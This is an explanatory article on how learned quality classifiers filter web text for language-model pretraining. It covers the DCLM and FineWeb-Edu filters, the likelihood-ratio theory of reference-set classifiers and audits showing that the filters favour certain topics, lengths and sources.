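# What quality classifiers for pretraining data measure, and why they are hard to interpret and replicate

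## How training text is filtered, and four objections to learned filters

A quality classifier for pretraining data is a small trained model that scores each document in a large body of web text, so that the builders of a language model can drop the documents with low scores. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, often over trillions of tokens. Much of the text comes from the web, and groups that do not run their own crawlers usually take it from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots collected since 2007. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more arriving each month, which is too much for people to sort, so programs do it.

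There are two kinds of program. A rule-based filter is a written test that anyone can read and rerun, such as a limit on the number of words. A learned filter is a model trained to score documents, and it gets its standard of quality from its training examples. Caswell, Wang and Papadimitriou (2023), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff with BREAD*, raised four objections to learned filters: they are harder to interpret, they may select for something other than quality, such as subject matter, they tend to work only for the languages in their training data, and other groups cannot replicate them unless someone releases an implementation. The researchers were thinking of a tool for cleaning translation data, but learned filters have since become a standard step in building language models, so the objections now apply much more widely.

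### From crawl to training text

Raw crawl data makes poor training text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) mentions boilerplate and gibberish, and suggests that such text harms a model, possibly because it is unrelated to most of the model's later uses. Albalak and colleagues recount that the most common sequences of thirteen tokens in the Pile, an early public corpus, were repeated characters, and that a string of dashes appeared 11 million times. But filtering too heavily may leave too little text for a large model, because a training run normally passes over its data only once or a few times.

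Most pipelines follow roughly the same order, beginning with text extraction. A web page arrives as HTML, with menus and footers around the main text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in it, so they ran a separate extraction program over the HTML. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) did the same. The project, DCLM for short, is a public testbed in which research groups filter the same crawled text in different ways, train models on the results with a fixed recipe and compare the models.

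Language identification comes next. Many pipelines use fastText, a library for quick text classification, whose ready-made identifier covers 176 languages and handles about 1,000 documents a second on one processor core. Builders choose the minimum confidence score for keeping text. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept pages with an English score of at least 0.65. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) used a threshold of 0.5 for *Dolma*, a public corpus of three trillion tokens, and still removed 61.7% of their data at this step. A trained model therefore removes much of the data before quality filtering begins. Language identifiers are also biased against minority dialects such as African-American Vernacular English, though Albalak and colleagues note that a lower threshold can reduce this bias.

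Written rules then remove pages that contain little prose, and deduplication removes copies. A common deduplication method is MinHash, which finds near-copies without comparing every pair of pages. FineWeb's version splits each page into overlapping five-word sequences, hashes these into 112 numbers, and divides the numbers into 14 buckets of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one bucket. For pages with a similarity of *s*, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85.

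The learned filter usually comes last, when the web pool, the crawled text that a filter has to sort, has the fewest pages left to score. FineWeb's pool held about 36 trillion tokens after language identification and the first rules, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after some further rules. The learned filter then cut it to 1.3 trillion. Its retention, the share of the pool that it kept, was under 9%, far lower than that of any of the rules on their own.

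### The Gopher rules

Many later pipelines borrow their filtering rules from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. Its builders wanted simple, easy-to-understand tests, and a page had to pass all of them.

| Property of the page | Condition for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Ratio of symbols to words | at most 0.1 for hash signs, and the same for ellipses |
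| Lines that start with a bullet point | at most 90% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | at most 30% |
| Words with at least one alphabetic character | at least 80% |
| Common English words | at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |

Another thirteen limits deal with repetition. For instance, a page is removed if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if its most frequent pair of words makes up more than 20% of its characters.

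Such rules are attractive because every removal comes with a reason that can be checked. A page with 38 words falls 12 short of the minimum length, and anyone with the same text can confirm it. The reason may still be a bad one, since every haiku fails the length test. Albalak and colleagues observe that rules work on surface statistics and do not judge content. Lists of forbidden words, for example, can remove legal and medical pages, and a rule that discards computer code with suspiciously uniform line lengths would discard poems if applied to ordinary text. The rules also depend on language. The last row of the table works only for English, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a web corpus built largely on Gopher's rules, cautions that they need adapting for each new language.

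Writing a rule can also resemble training a filter. Gopher's thresholds seem to have been chosen by judgment, but Penedo and colleagues found some of FineWeb's by comparing two sets of pages from a 2013 crawl. They had seen that one set was worse, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They computed over fifty statistics on both sets, picked those whose distributions differed, and placed cutoffs where the worse set was more concentrated. They tested the resulting sixteen candidate rules by training small models and kept three, including one that drops pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. These rules were shaped by labeled examples of better and worse text, as a learned filter is, but a person can still read them.

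### Filters that compare pages with a reference set

The older way to build a learned filter requires a reference set, a small collection that the builders take as an example of good text. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a reference set of WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to), books and Wikipedia from unfiltered Common Crawl, and scored each crawled page by how much it resembled the reference set. OpenAI kept a page if a random number drawn for it exceeded one minus its score, so that some pages unlike the reference set got through. Other builders trained a language model on Wikipedia and kept the pages with low perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

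DCLM's filter is also a reference-set classifier, but its reference set is unusual. Li and colleagues assembled about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negatives were a random sample of web text that had already passed rules like Gopher's.

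On these examples they trained a fastText classifier. It holds a list of numbers, a vector, for every word and every pair of adjacent words. To score a page with *N* such features, it averages their vectors and passes the average through a single weighted sum:

score = σ( *w* · (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *N* )

Here the *v*s are the vectors of the features on the page, *w* is a vector of weights, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and all the *v*s until positives score high and negatives low. The weighted sum of the average vector equals the average of the vectors' weighted sums, so each word or pair makes a separate contribution, and word order affects the score only through pairs of neighboring words. Li and colleagues ran the classifier over the pool and kept the top 10% of documents.

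The negative examples were ordinary pages that the rules had let through, some of them presumably excellent. The labels record where each text came from, and nobody had judged individual documents good or bad. Li and colleagues chose this reference set and threshold because models trained on the filtered text did best on benchmarks, ahead of models whose data was filtered using more conventional reference sets such as Wikipedia. This is a sound way to choose a filter if benchmark scores are the aim, but it doesn't show which property of the text the classifier responds to.

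### Filters that imitate a rubric

FineWeb-Edu, the 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb, was selected using written criteria. Penedo and colleagues took 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, score each from 0 to 5 for educational value. On the prompt's additive scale, a page earns one point for some basic information relevant to educational topics, even if it also contains advertising, and another if it addresses elements of education, even if it doesn't follow educational standards closely. The third point is for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, the fourth for something like a textbook chapter at grade-school level, and the fifth for outstanding teaching material without complex content. Llama 3 had to justify its total in up to 100 words before giving it. Penedo and colleagues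 emphasized school level to keep the model from favoring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

Running Llama 3, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), over all of FineWeb would have taken far too much computing, so they trained a much smaller model to predict its scores. They started with Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a model of about 110 million parameters that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content. They left this model unchanged and trained only a linear regression on top of it, with one weight for each number in the embedding, to predict Llama 3's scores on 410,000 of the pages. They used the remaining 50,000 to check the predictions. They round each prediction to a whole number and keep pages that get 3 or more, so the real cutoff is near 2.5. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

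At a threshold of 3, the small model reached an F1 score of 82% on the check pages. A page counts as worth keeping here if Llama 3 gave it at least 3. F1 combines the share of pages kept by the filter that are worth keeping with the share of pages worth keeping that the filter keeps. The filter could drift from its rubric in two places, and F1 measures only one of them, how well the small model reproduces Llama 3's judgments. It doesn't measure whether Llama 3 applied the criteria as a teacher would.

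A rubric classifier's target is easier to understand than that of DCLM's filter, because it is written in plain English. Its score is harder to interpret, because it is computed from an embedding, whose individual numbers have no meaning that a reader could look up. The fastText score that DCLM uses can be broken down into contributions from words and word pairs.

### Why some builders avoided learned filters

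The Gopher team decided against GPT-3's recipe, mainly because a classifier trained on a "gold" set, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit, might favor the people who write such pages and erase dialects and sociolects (the ways of speaking particular to social groups). They also considered ranking pages by their likelihood under an existing language model. They rejected this because repetitive text can be very likely without being good, scoring every page takes a lot of compute, and the ranking could also introduce bias. They called for research on filters that preserve the coverage of dialects.

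*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, on the web corpus behind the Falcon models, turned this caution into a design principle called neutral filtering. To avoid introducing further biases, the builders used no machine-learned filter except for language identification, and focused on strict deduplication instead. Soldaini and colleagues cited both teams' arguments when they built the first version of Dolma, and combined all of Gopher's rules with a rule from C4, an older corpus, that drops paragraphs that do not end in punctuation. They also objected to the term "quality filter" because, they wrote, readers may take quality to mean that a text is informative or comprehensive, while the filters in use select by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

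All three teams used trained models but chose not to use them to judge quality. All three identified languages with classifiers, the Gopher team removed explicit pages with Google's SafeSearch, and Soldaini and colleagues trained two fastText classifiers to remove hateful and sexual content. The argument about dialects may also apply to these classifiers, since a classifier for hateful language can misjudge the speech of a minority, a danger that Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge.

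In their 2024 survey, Albalak and colleagues called it an open question whether quality filters were beneficial, and cited these three corpora as evidence. Developers soon adopted learned filters because they improved benchmark results. Penedo and colleagues report that Meta and Microsoft had already used classifiers for educational content on the private training data for Llama 3 and Phi-3, and FineWeb-Edu made the technique public. Li and colleagues name Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2 among the later projects that built on DCLM's benchmark or methods. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which had led the work on Dolma. The worry about dialects went largely unanswered, and Li and colleagues list fairness and coverage of other languages among the issues DCLM had yet to address.

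### The four objections and what they predict

Caswell and colleagues raised their four objections while explaining why the scoring methods they released with BREAD, their benchmark for detecting repetitive boilerplate in 360 languages, were simple counts of repeated characters. They objected to "neural metrics or complex ensembles" and gave Bicleaner as an example.

Bicleaner cleans parallel corpora, which are collections of sentences paired with their translations, used to train translation systems. *Bifixer and Bicleaner* (Ramírez-Sánchez, Zaragoza-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool with three layers. First, 37 written rules remove obvious failures, such as pairs whose two sentences differ greatly in length or are in the same language. A small language model then removes sentences that do not read fluently. Finally, a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many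 decision trees, gives each remaining pair a score from 0 to 1. The official releases of ParaCrawl, the corpus for which the tool was made, contain only pairs that score above 0.7. *Bicleaner AI* (Zaragoza-Bernabeu, Bañón and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that replaces the random forest with a neural network.

Caswell and colleagues grant that learned filters are often effective. None of their objections is that these filters fail, so showing that a filter produces a better language model would not refute any of them, and each has to be tested separately.

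The interpretability objection is that learned filters are harder to interpret than counts and limits. When one of Bicleaner's 37 rules rejects a pair, the user can find out which rule it was, but a score of 0.69 from the forest doesn't show what produced it. If the objection holds for pretraining filters, people who know exactly how a filter was made should still be bad at predicting which pages it keeps, and changes that don't affect a page's value, such as changes to its layout, should change its score. The objection would be much weaker if a few readable properties accounted for most of the score. That is at least conceivable for DCLM's filter, because it calculates scores word by word.

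Caswell and colleagues' second objection is that such filters "may filter on artifacts like domain, rather than quality". An artifact is a property that correlates with the label in the training examples but is not what the label is meant to indicate. Domain here means a page's topic and type, such as a recipe or a forum thread about football, not its web address. If they are right, retention will differ widely between domains even where the writing is equally good, scores will separate good pages from bad ones poorly within a single domain, and a builder could get much of a filter's benefit by changing the mix of domains directly.

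This objection fits pretraining filters better than it fits Bicleaner. Zaragoza-Bernabeu and colleagues made their negative examples by damaging the positive ones: they paired sentences with the wrong translations, left out words, or swapped words for others of similar frequency. They also capped each source at a third of the training pairs. The good and bad examples therefore cover the same subjects, so a classifier cannot separate them by subject alone. DCLM's positives and negatives come from different places, so its classifier can separate them using almost any difference between an explanation on Reddit and an average web page. The Gopher paper's concern about gold sets is similar, with dialect as the artifact. FineWeb-Edu's problem is more one of definition. School subjects are part of what its rubric rewards, so the classifier's preference for them is not an artifact, though it may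 be a poor stand-in for quality.

Bicleaner's history supports what Caswell and colleagues say about languages. The tool needs a trained model for each pair of languages, and *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024) needed nine new models to include nine unsupported pairs, bringing the total from 36 to 45. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the individual Bicleaner AI models ranged from 0.915 for Spanish and Catalan down to 0.657 for Spanish and Basque. Zaragoza-Bernabeu and colleagues also trained one multilingual model, which scored 0.710, and noted that it can handle languages absent from its training examples. But they measured that score on the languages it had trained on, so it doesn't test that ability. If the objection holds for pretraining, a filter trained on English will rank pages in other languages little better than chance.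 That seems close to inevitable for a fastText model, which has no useful vectors for words that were not in its training data. It is much less certain for a filter on top of a multilingual embedding model, which can represent a text and its translation with similar numbers.

The objection about replication applies "unless a public implementation is released". Bicleaner has public code and ready-made models for more than thirty language pairs, but naming it does not specify which model produced a set of scores. Ramírez-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, trained new models for their own experiments because the standard ones had learned from the corpora they wanted to examine. Caswell and colleagues attach a signature to each of their own scores that records every setting, so that a later paper can state exactly which variant it used. If the objection is right, two groups that follow the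 same published description of a learned filter, without the trained model, should keep noticeably different pages. Nobody has to rebuild the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters from a description, because their builders released the models, and Penedo and colleagues also released the prompt and Llama 3's scores. The training data for Llama 3 and Phi-3 remains private, and outsiders have only descriptions of the filters used to select it.

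## What the score measures in theory

A reference-set classifier is trained on labels that record where each text came from, so its score estimates how likely a new text is to have come from the reference set.

### The ideal score

Suppose a builder draws equal numbers of training examples from the reference set and the web pool. Write p_ref(x) for the probability that a random draw from the reference set is document x, and p_pool(x) for the same probability in the pool. Given a document without its label, Bayes' rule yields the probability that it came from the reference set:

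s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, take this as the score of an ideal filter. Dividing top and bottom by p_pool(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_pool(x)

The likelihood ratio r is a document's probability under the reference set divided by its probability under the pool. A ratio of 1 gives a score s of 0.5, and a ratio of 4 gives 0.8. Since s always rises with r, ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio. *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (Grangier and Iter, 2021) points out that a classifier's odds, s/(1 − s), are proportional to r even when the numbers of reference and pool examples are unequal, so unequal numbers change the scores but not the order.

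Because the pool is in the denominator, a page's score depends on what else is in the pool. If encyclopedic articles became more common, for example, each one's ratio would fall. A kind of page that never occurs in the reference set has a ratio of zero, however good it is. This is a practical worry, since Albalak and colleagues think any reference set is unlikely to include examples of all the text people would call high-quality.

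To see where domain comes in, let d be the domain of document x. The ratio then splits into two factors:

r(x) = (p_ref(d) / p_pool(d)) × (p_ref(x | d) / p_pool(x | d))

The domain factor, on the left, is the domain's share of the reference set divided by its share of the pool. The within-domain factor compares the document with others in the same domain. It is higher for the kinds of pages that the reference set overrepresents within a domain, which may include better pages, short pages, or pages in standard dialect. The classifier outputs only the product of the two factors, and the formula does not separate domain from quality.

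### An example with four kinds of page

In a hypothetical pool of encyclopedic and forum pages, half the pages in each domain are good. A builder assembles a reference set in which 81% of pages are good, but 90% are encyclopedic. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the builder keeps the reference set's proportion of good pages within each domain but matches the mix of domains to the pool's.

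| Kind of page | Share of pool | Share of reference set | Ratio | Share of matched reference set | Ratio after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good encyclopedic | 5% | 72% | 14.4 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bad encyclopedic | 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Good forum | 45% | 9% | 0.2 | 81% | 1.8 |
| Bad forum | 45% | 1% | 0.02 | 9% | 0.2 |

With the original reference set, a bad encyclopedic page has eighteen times the ratio of a good forum page. A builder who keeps the top 10% of the pool keeps every encyclopedic page and discards every forum page. Half the kept pages are good, the same share as in the pool, so the filter changes the mix of domains without changing the average quality.

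Bad encyclopedic pages outrank good forum pages because the domain factor differs more between them than the within-domain factor does. The domain factor is 9 for encyclopedic pages and 1/9 for forum pages, an 81-fold advantage for encyclopedic pages. The within-domain factor is 1.8 for a good forum page and 0.4 for a bad encyclopedic one, a 4.5-fold advantage for the forum page. Some imbalance in the reference set would have been harmless, because good forum pages would have ranked higher as long as less than a third of the set was encyclopedic.

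After matching, every good page scores higher than every bad one, so a filter that kept the top half of the pool would keep exactly the good pages. A filter that kept the top 10% would still keep only forum pages, because good forum pages score 1.8 and good pages from the other domain score 1.6. A builder who wants both domains has to rank the pages in each domain separately. This also works with the original reference set, because the domain factor is then the same for every page in a ranking.

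*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a procedure of this kind. The developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics, ranked the pages in each topic by quality score, and divided each ranking into 20 equal tiers. They could then choose how much to take from each of the 480 groups. They divided pages by topic but not by format, so any preference in the scores for encyclopedic articles over forum threads on the same topic would remain.

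Matching domains does not remove other artifacts. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier with OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and model-written answers, as its reference set gave higher scores to shorter texts, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than those in the pool. The preference persisted when they changed the length limits on the reference texts, and disappeared only when they chose negative examples of similar length. An ideal classifier would have had the same preference, since a short text is more likely to have come from OpenOrca.

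### The same ratio in machine translation

Machine translation researchers used nearly the same ratio a decade before GPT-3, explicitly to select for domain. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted sentences from a large news collection that would help to model European Parliament debates. They assumed that an unidentified part of the collection had the same distribution as the debates. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence belongs to this part is its likelihood ratio (debates over news) multiplied by the part's share of the collection. That share is unknown but the same for every sentence, so they ignored it and looked for the best threshold on the ratio.

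They estimated the two probabilities with two small language models, took the logarithm of the ratio and divided it by the number of words. The result, with its sign reversed, is the difference between two cross-entropies (a cross-entropy is the logarithm of a perplexity), so the method became known as cross-entropy difference selection. Dividing by the number of words changed the score's correlation with sentence length from −0.92 to 0.04. Selecting by the undivided score was not significantly better than selecting at random. DCLM's fastText score has much the same form and also averages over a page's words.

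Moore and Lewis also showed that the denominator is useful. It keeps sentences from scoring well just because they are probable in any kind of text. A model trained on the whole news collection had a perplexity of 135 on held-out debates. Choosing training sentences by their perplexity under the debate model alone, as some builders later did with a Wikipedia model, lowered this to 124 at best, using 36% of the collection. Choosing by the ratio lowered it to 101, using less than 7%.

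Axelrod, He and Gao (2011), in *Domain Adaptation via Pseudo In-Domain Data Selection*, used the method to pick training pairs for translating Chinese travel conversations. Training on less than 1% of the 12 million available pairs, selected by a variant that scored both languages, improved BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 1.8 points over training on all of them. Axelrod and colleagues called the selected text "pseudo in-domain" because it still differed from real travel conversations. The best language model trained on it had a perplexity of 76.8 on held-out conversations, against 36.96 for a model trained on real ones. Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, later criticized the method for treating the two collections as opposite ends of a single spectrum. The score measures any difference between the collections, so if both have the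 same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the method can't rank them.

Classifiers then replaced pairs of language models. *On the Complementarity of Data Selection and Fine Tuning for Domain Adaptation* (Iter and Grangier, 2021) reported that domain classifiers often selected more useful data than cross-entropy differences. In *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024), Grangier, Fan and colleagues trained such a classifier with specialist texts as positives and a sample of general web text as negatives, then kept the web documents that scored above a threshold. Reference-set quality filters are built the same way. However, Grangier and colleagues describe the score as the probability that a document belongs to the target domain, and treat quality separately.

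*Dynamically Composing Domain-Data Selection with Clean-Data Selection by "Co-Curricular Learning"* (Wang, Caswell and Chelba, 2019) uses separate scores for domain and for quality, or cleanliness. The domain score is the cross-entropy difference for the source sentence. The cleanliness score has the same form but uses the probability of the translation given the source sentence, comparing a translation model before and after further training on a few thousand trusted pairs. The paper illustrates the difference with three English–Chinese pairs: a well-translated travel phrase, a badly translated travel phrase and a well-translated medical sentence. Selecting by domain removes the medical sentence and selecting by cleanliness removes the bad translation, so both scores are needed to isolate the well-translated travel phrase.

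The two scores also had different effects on trained systems. On noisy English–French web data, selecting by domain raised BLEU on a test of spoken language from 34.6 to 35.7, selecting by cleanliness raised it to 36.6, and combining the two scores raised it to 37.1. On a cleaner collection, the two scores gave similar gains, with domain raising BLEU from 36.5 to 37.6 and cleanliness raising it to 37.4.

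Translation data makes this separation possible because every example has two parts. Grangier and Iter show that the full ratio for a sentence pair is the ratio for the source sentence multiplied by the ratio for the translation given the source. Leaving out the source ratio ignores any mismatch in domain, which is useful when looking for bad translations. A web page has no source sentence to condition on, so the closest substitute is probably to rank pages within a topic, as the Olmo 3 developers did.

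### Cutting off and sampling

Builders often explain reference-set filters by saying that the reference set is too small to train on, so the filter finds more text like it. Nait Saada and colleagues show that even an ideal classifier would not do this. Suppose a filter keeps a share k of the pool, namely the documents whose ratio is at least τ. Above the cut-off, the kept documents have the distribution p_pool(x)/k, and since p_pool(x) equals p_ref(x)/r(x), this can be rewritten in terms of the reference set:

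p_kept(x) = w(x) · p_ref(x), where w(x) = 1 / (k · r(x)) if r(x) ≥ τ, and w(x) = 0 otherwise

If the weight were 1 everywhere, the kept text would have the reference distribution. Instead, the cut-off gives zero weight to every part of that distribution with a low ratio, including good text of kinds that are common in the pool. All of the filtering happens at this cut-off. Above it, the weight falls as the ratio rises, so the documents that barely passed are the most overrepresented relative to the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues are less exact in places, as when they write that the filter puts more weight on documents far from the pool. That is true of kept documents compared with dropped ones, but among kept documents, those farther from the pool get less weight.

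In the example, a 10% cut gives good encyclopedic pages a weight of 0.69 and bad ones a weight of 2.78. The bad ones grow from 18% of the reference set to 50% of the kept text, and the forum pages, which make up a tenth of the reference set, disappear. A model trained on such text may not predict the reference set well, and Nait Saada and colleagues found cases in which tight filtering made it worse than no filtering.

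Importance sampling targets the reference distribution itself. It uses the same ratio as a sampling weight, so a document with twice the ratio is twice as likely to be drawn. Good forum pages make up 45% of the pool in the example and have a ratio of 0.2, so they make up 45% × 0.2 = 9% of the sample, which is their share of the reference set. The other three kinds of page also match their reference shares, and 81% of the sample is good. This works only for samples of up to about 7% of the pool, after which the good encyclopedic pages run out. In importance sampling, p_ref determines how often each document ends up in the sample. Nait Saada and colleagues contrast the two methods less accurately, saying that importance sampling would rank documents by p_ref alone.

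*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) uses coin flips to illustrate the difference between taking the highest-weighted examples and sampling by weight. The pool of flips is 90% heads and 10% tails, and the goal is to choose ten that look like flips of a fair coin. Tails have a weight of 5 and heads a weight of 0.56, so taking the ten flips with the highest weights yields ten tails. Sampling by weight yielded 44% heads on average from a pool of 100 flips, 47% from 200 and 50% from 500.

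For text, Xie and colleagues estimate the ratio from counts of words and adjacent word pairs, hashed into 10,000 buckets, and they match the selected text to the reference set only in these counts. They used Wikipedia and books as the reference set, selected text from the Pile, and tested the resulting models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Sampling documents by weight gave an average score of 82.3, against 81.4 for taking the documents with the highest weights and 80.3 for selecting at random. GPT-3's rule also let some low-scoring documents through at random, but Xie and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about the distribution of the selected text.

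Importance sampling also fails to separate domain from quality. It reproduces the reference set's mix of domains, so 90% of the sample in the example is encyclopedic. Grangier and colleagues' own method, CRISP, uses the domain factor alone. It groups the pool into clusters of similar text and draws from each cluster as often as the reference set does. This assumes that reference text and pool text within a cluster are alike. With the example's two domains as clusters, CRISP would return 90% encyclopedic pages, half of them bad. But Grangier and colleagues tried up to 16.7 million clusters, and clusters that small may well separate good writing from bad. How much of a filter's effect counts as domain therefore depends partly on how narrowly the domains are defined.

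### Filters with a rubric, and the limits of the theory

A rubric classifier has no reference set, so the argument about ratios does not apply to it. The score that Llama 3 gives a page for FineWeb-Edu does not depend on how common such pages are in the pool. However, the criteria can still favor some domains. For example, one point is for concepts from school curricula, which a plain summary of photosynthesis can earn but a lucid forum thread about repairing a gearbox probably cannot. The description of the fourth point in Penedo and colleagues' prompt also mentions exercises and solutions, which favors a format as well as a subject.

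A builder who objects to these preferences has to rewrite the rubric or rank pages within domains, because there is no reference set to rebalance. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a multilingual filter that uses FineWeb-Edu's prompt and adds only information about the language, so the same preference for school subjects now applies well beyond English.

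The theory shows that a reference-set classifier can select for domain at the expense of quality, but not how much real filters do so. That depends on how much the reference set's domains differ from the pool's, how strongly the reference set favors good pages within each domain, and what the classifier can detect. A fastText model can recognize a subject from its vocabulary but is unlikely to detect a false claim or a bad argument, so a real filter may select for domain more than the ideal one would.

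The share of good pages also depends on the cut-off, and a stricter cut-off doesn't always raise it. With the same classifier, keeping 5% of the pool in the example gives only good pages, keeping 10% gives half good and half bad, and keeping 55% gives 91% good pages. Real pools have far more than four kinds of page, and finding out what a filter does to them requires counting the pages it keeps.

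## Audits of what filters keep and discard

To audit a filter, researchers run it over text whose source they know and compare how much it keeps from each source. This doesn't require explaining the filter's scores, so it works for both classifiers and written rules. A filter that ignored domain would keep roughly the same share of every kind of page. None of the filters below comes close to that, although a skew does not always mean the filter is flawed.

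### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, studied whose writing GPT-3's filter would have kept. They trained their own version of the classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The articles all belong to one genre, but the students who wrote them live in varied circumstances, and public records describe each school and its surroundings. The schools are not a random sample, because they all used the same website template.

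For 10,000 opinion pieces, the researchers fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each property on the score while holding the others constant. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and a piece about sports scored 25 points higher. Each doubling of length raised the score by 9 points, and using first- or second-person pronouns lowered it by 5. These properties explained a third of the variation in scores. The regression doesn't measure how well the pieces were written, but differences in how well teenagers write about each topic seem unlikely to explain gaps this large.

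Average scores also varied with a school's location. Across 968 schools, they rose with the share of local adults who have a college degree (a correlation of 0.30) and with home values (0.27), and fell with the share of the county's population that is rural (−0.30). Each effect was modest once the regression held the others constant. A school's average was one point higher if local home values were twice as high, or if the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Schools in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower than schools in an entirely urban one. Together, the demographic variables explained 14% of the variation between schools.

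This regression left out topic and length, which mattered so much for the opinion pieces. Student newspapers at wealthier schools may carry more political commentary or longer articles, in which case the classifier would be selecting by subject and length, and only indirectly by wealth. It would still drop the same students' writing, but a builder could narrow the gap by ranking pages within topics. Ranking within topics would not help if the classifier were responding to the students' dialect or style.

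Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with three outside standards. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a record of factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets without one, and found no significant difference between their scores. With samples this large, this implies that the share of articles above any given score differs by only about two percentage points between the groups.

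The next standard was a set of 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, with the examiners' marks. The marks had a correlation of only 0.12 with the classifier's scores. With the essay question held constant, essays with high marks scored about 7.5 points above those with low marks. With the marks held constant, essays on one question, whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, scored 67 points above essays on the baseline question. This is strong evidence for Caswell and colleagues' second objection, because the classifier responds far more to the subject than to the writing even among essays that share a format and a setting and that trained readers have judged.

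The last standard was the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below prize-winning nonfiction and novels, and even below a corpus of self-published fiction. Verse and dialogue are probably rare in the reference set, which would explain their low scores.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) audited filters on the open web, where it is usually hard to tell who wrote a page. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used these pages to identify each site's main topic and country and, for sites run by individuals, the owner's occupation. They then ran ten filters over another page chosen at random from each site. Four were reference-set classifiers with the same design and negative examples, differing only in the reference set. The others were a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, the Gopher rules and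 four language identifiers.

For most of the trained filters, they simulated a strict setting that keeps only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, and a lenient one that drops only the 10% with the lowest. A filter that ignored topic would keep 10% of each topic in the strict setting and drop 10% of each in the lenient one. The four reference-set classifiers did this instead:

| Reference set | Topics kept most (strict) | Topics dropped most (lenient) | Occupation kept most (strict) | Occupation dropped most (lenient) |
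|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | News 27%, film 24% | Homes 21%, real estate 18% | Correspondent 38% | Home inspector 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News 32%, writing 20% | Real estate 20%, homes 18% | Game developer 43% | Home inspector 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News 28%, clubs 23% | Blogs 21%, furniture and jewelry 20% | Correspondent 32% | Quilter 25% |
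| Wikipedia | Research 26%, film 25% | Cleaning services 22%, homes 20% | Laureate 35% | Wedding planner 21% |

News is the top topic for every reference set that includes pages linked from Reddit or cited by Wikipedia, but it isn't among the top five when the reference set is Wikipedia alone. Since nothing else about the classifiers changed, the reference set must account for the difference. Game developers do best when the reference set is pages that Reddit users linked to.

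The filtering method also affects the scores. The perplexity filter was trained on Wikipedia too, but its average scores for the 50 topics had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier, compared with 0.86 with those of a language identifier. The perplexity filter and the language identifier both gave low scores to lists of product names and specifications, presumably because these lists contain few ordinary English sentences.

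Topic explains only part of a page's score. Under the classifier modeled on GPT-3's, 16% of blog pages scored in the top tenth and 16% in the bottom tenth, so the scores must also reflect something that varies between blogs. But when Lucy and colleagues ran regressions on topic, length, continent and type of owner, many topics had stronger effects than any of the other categories, especially for the quality classifiers. Longer pages also scored higher under every trained filter except the perplexity filter.

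Some of the results don't fit the idea that filters favor privileged people. Individuals' pages did better than organizations' pages under all ten filters, and nearly always within the same topic too. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can pay editors. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Pages by people in prestigious occupations scored higher under the quality classifiers, but the effect was small, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product.

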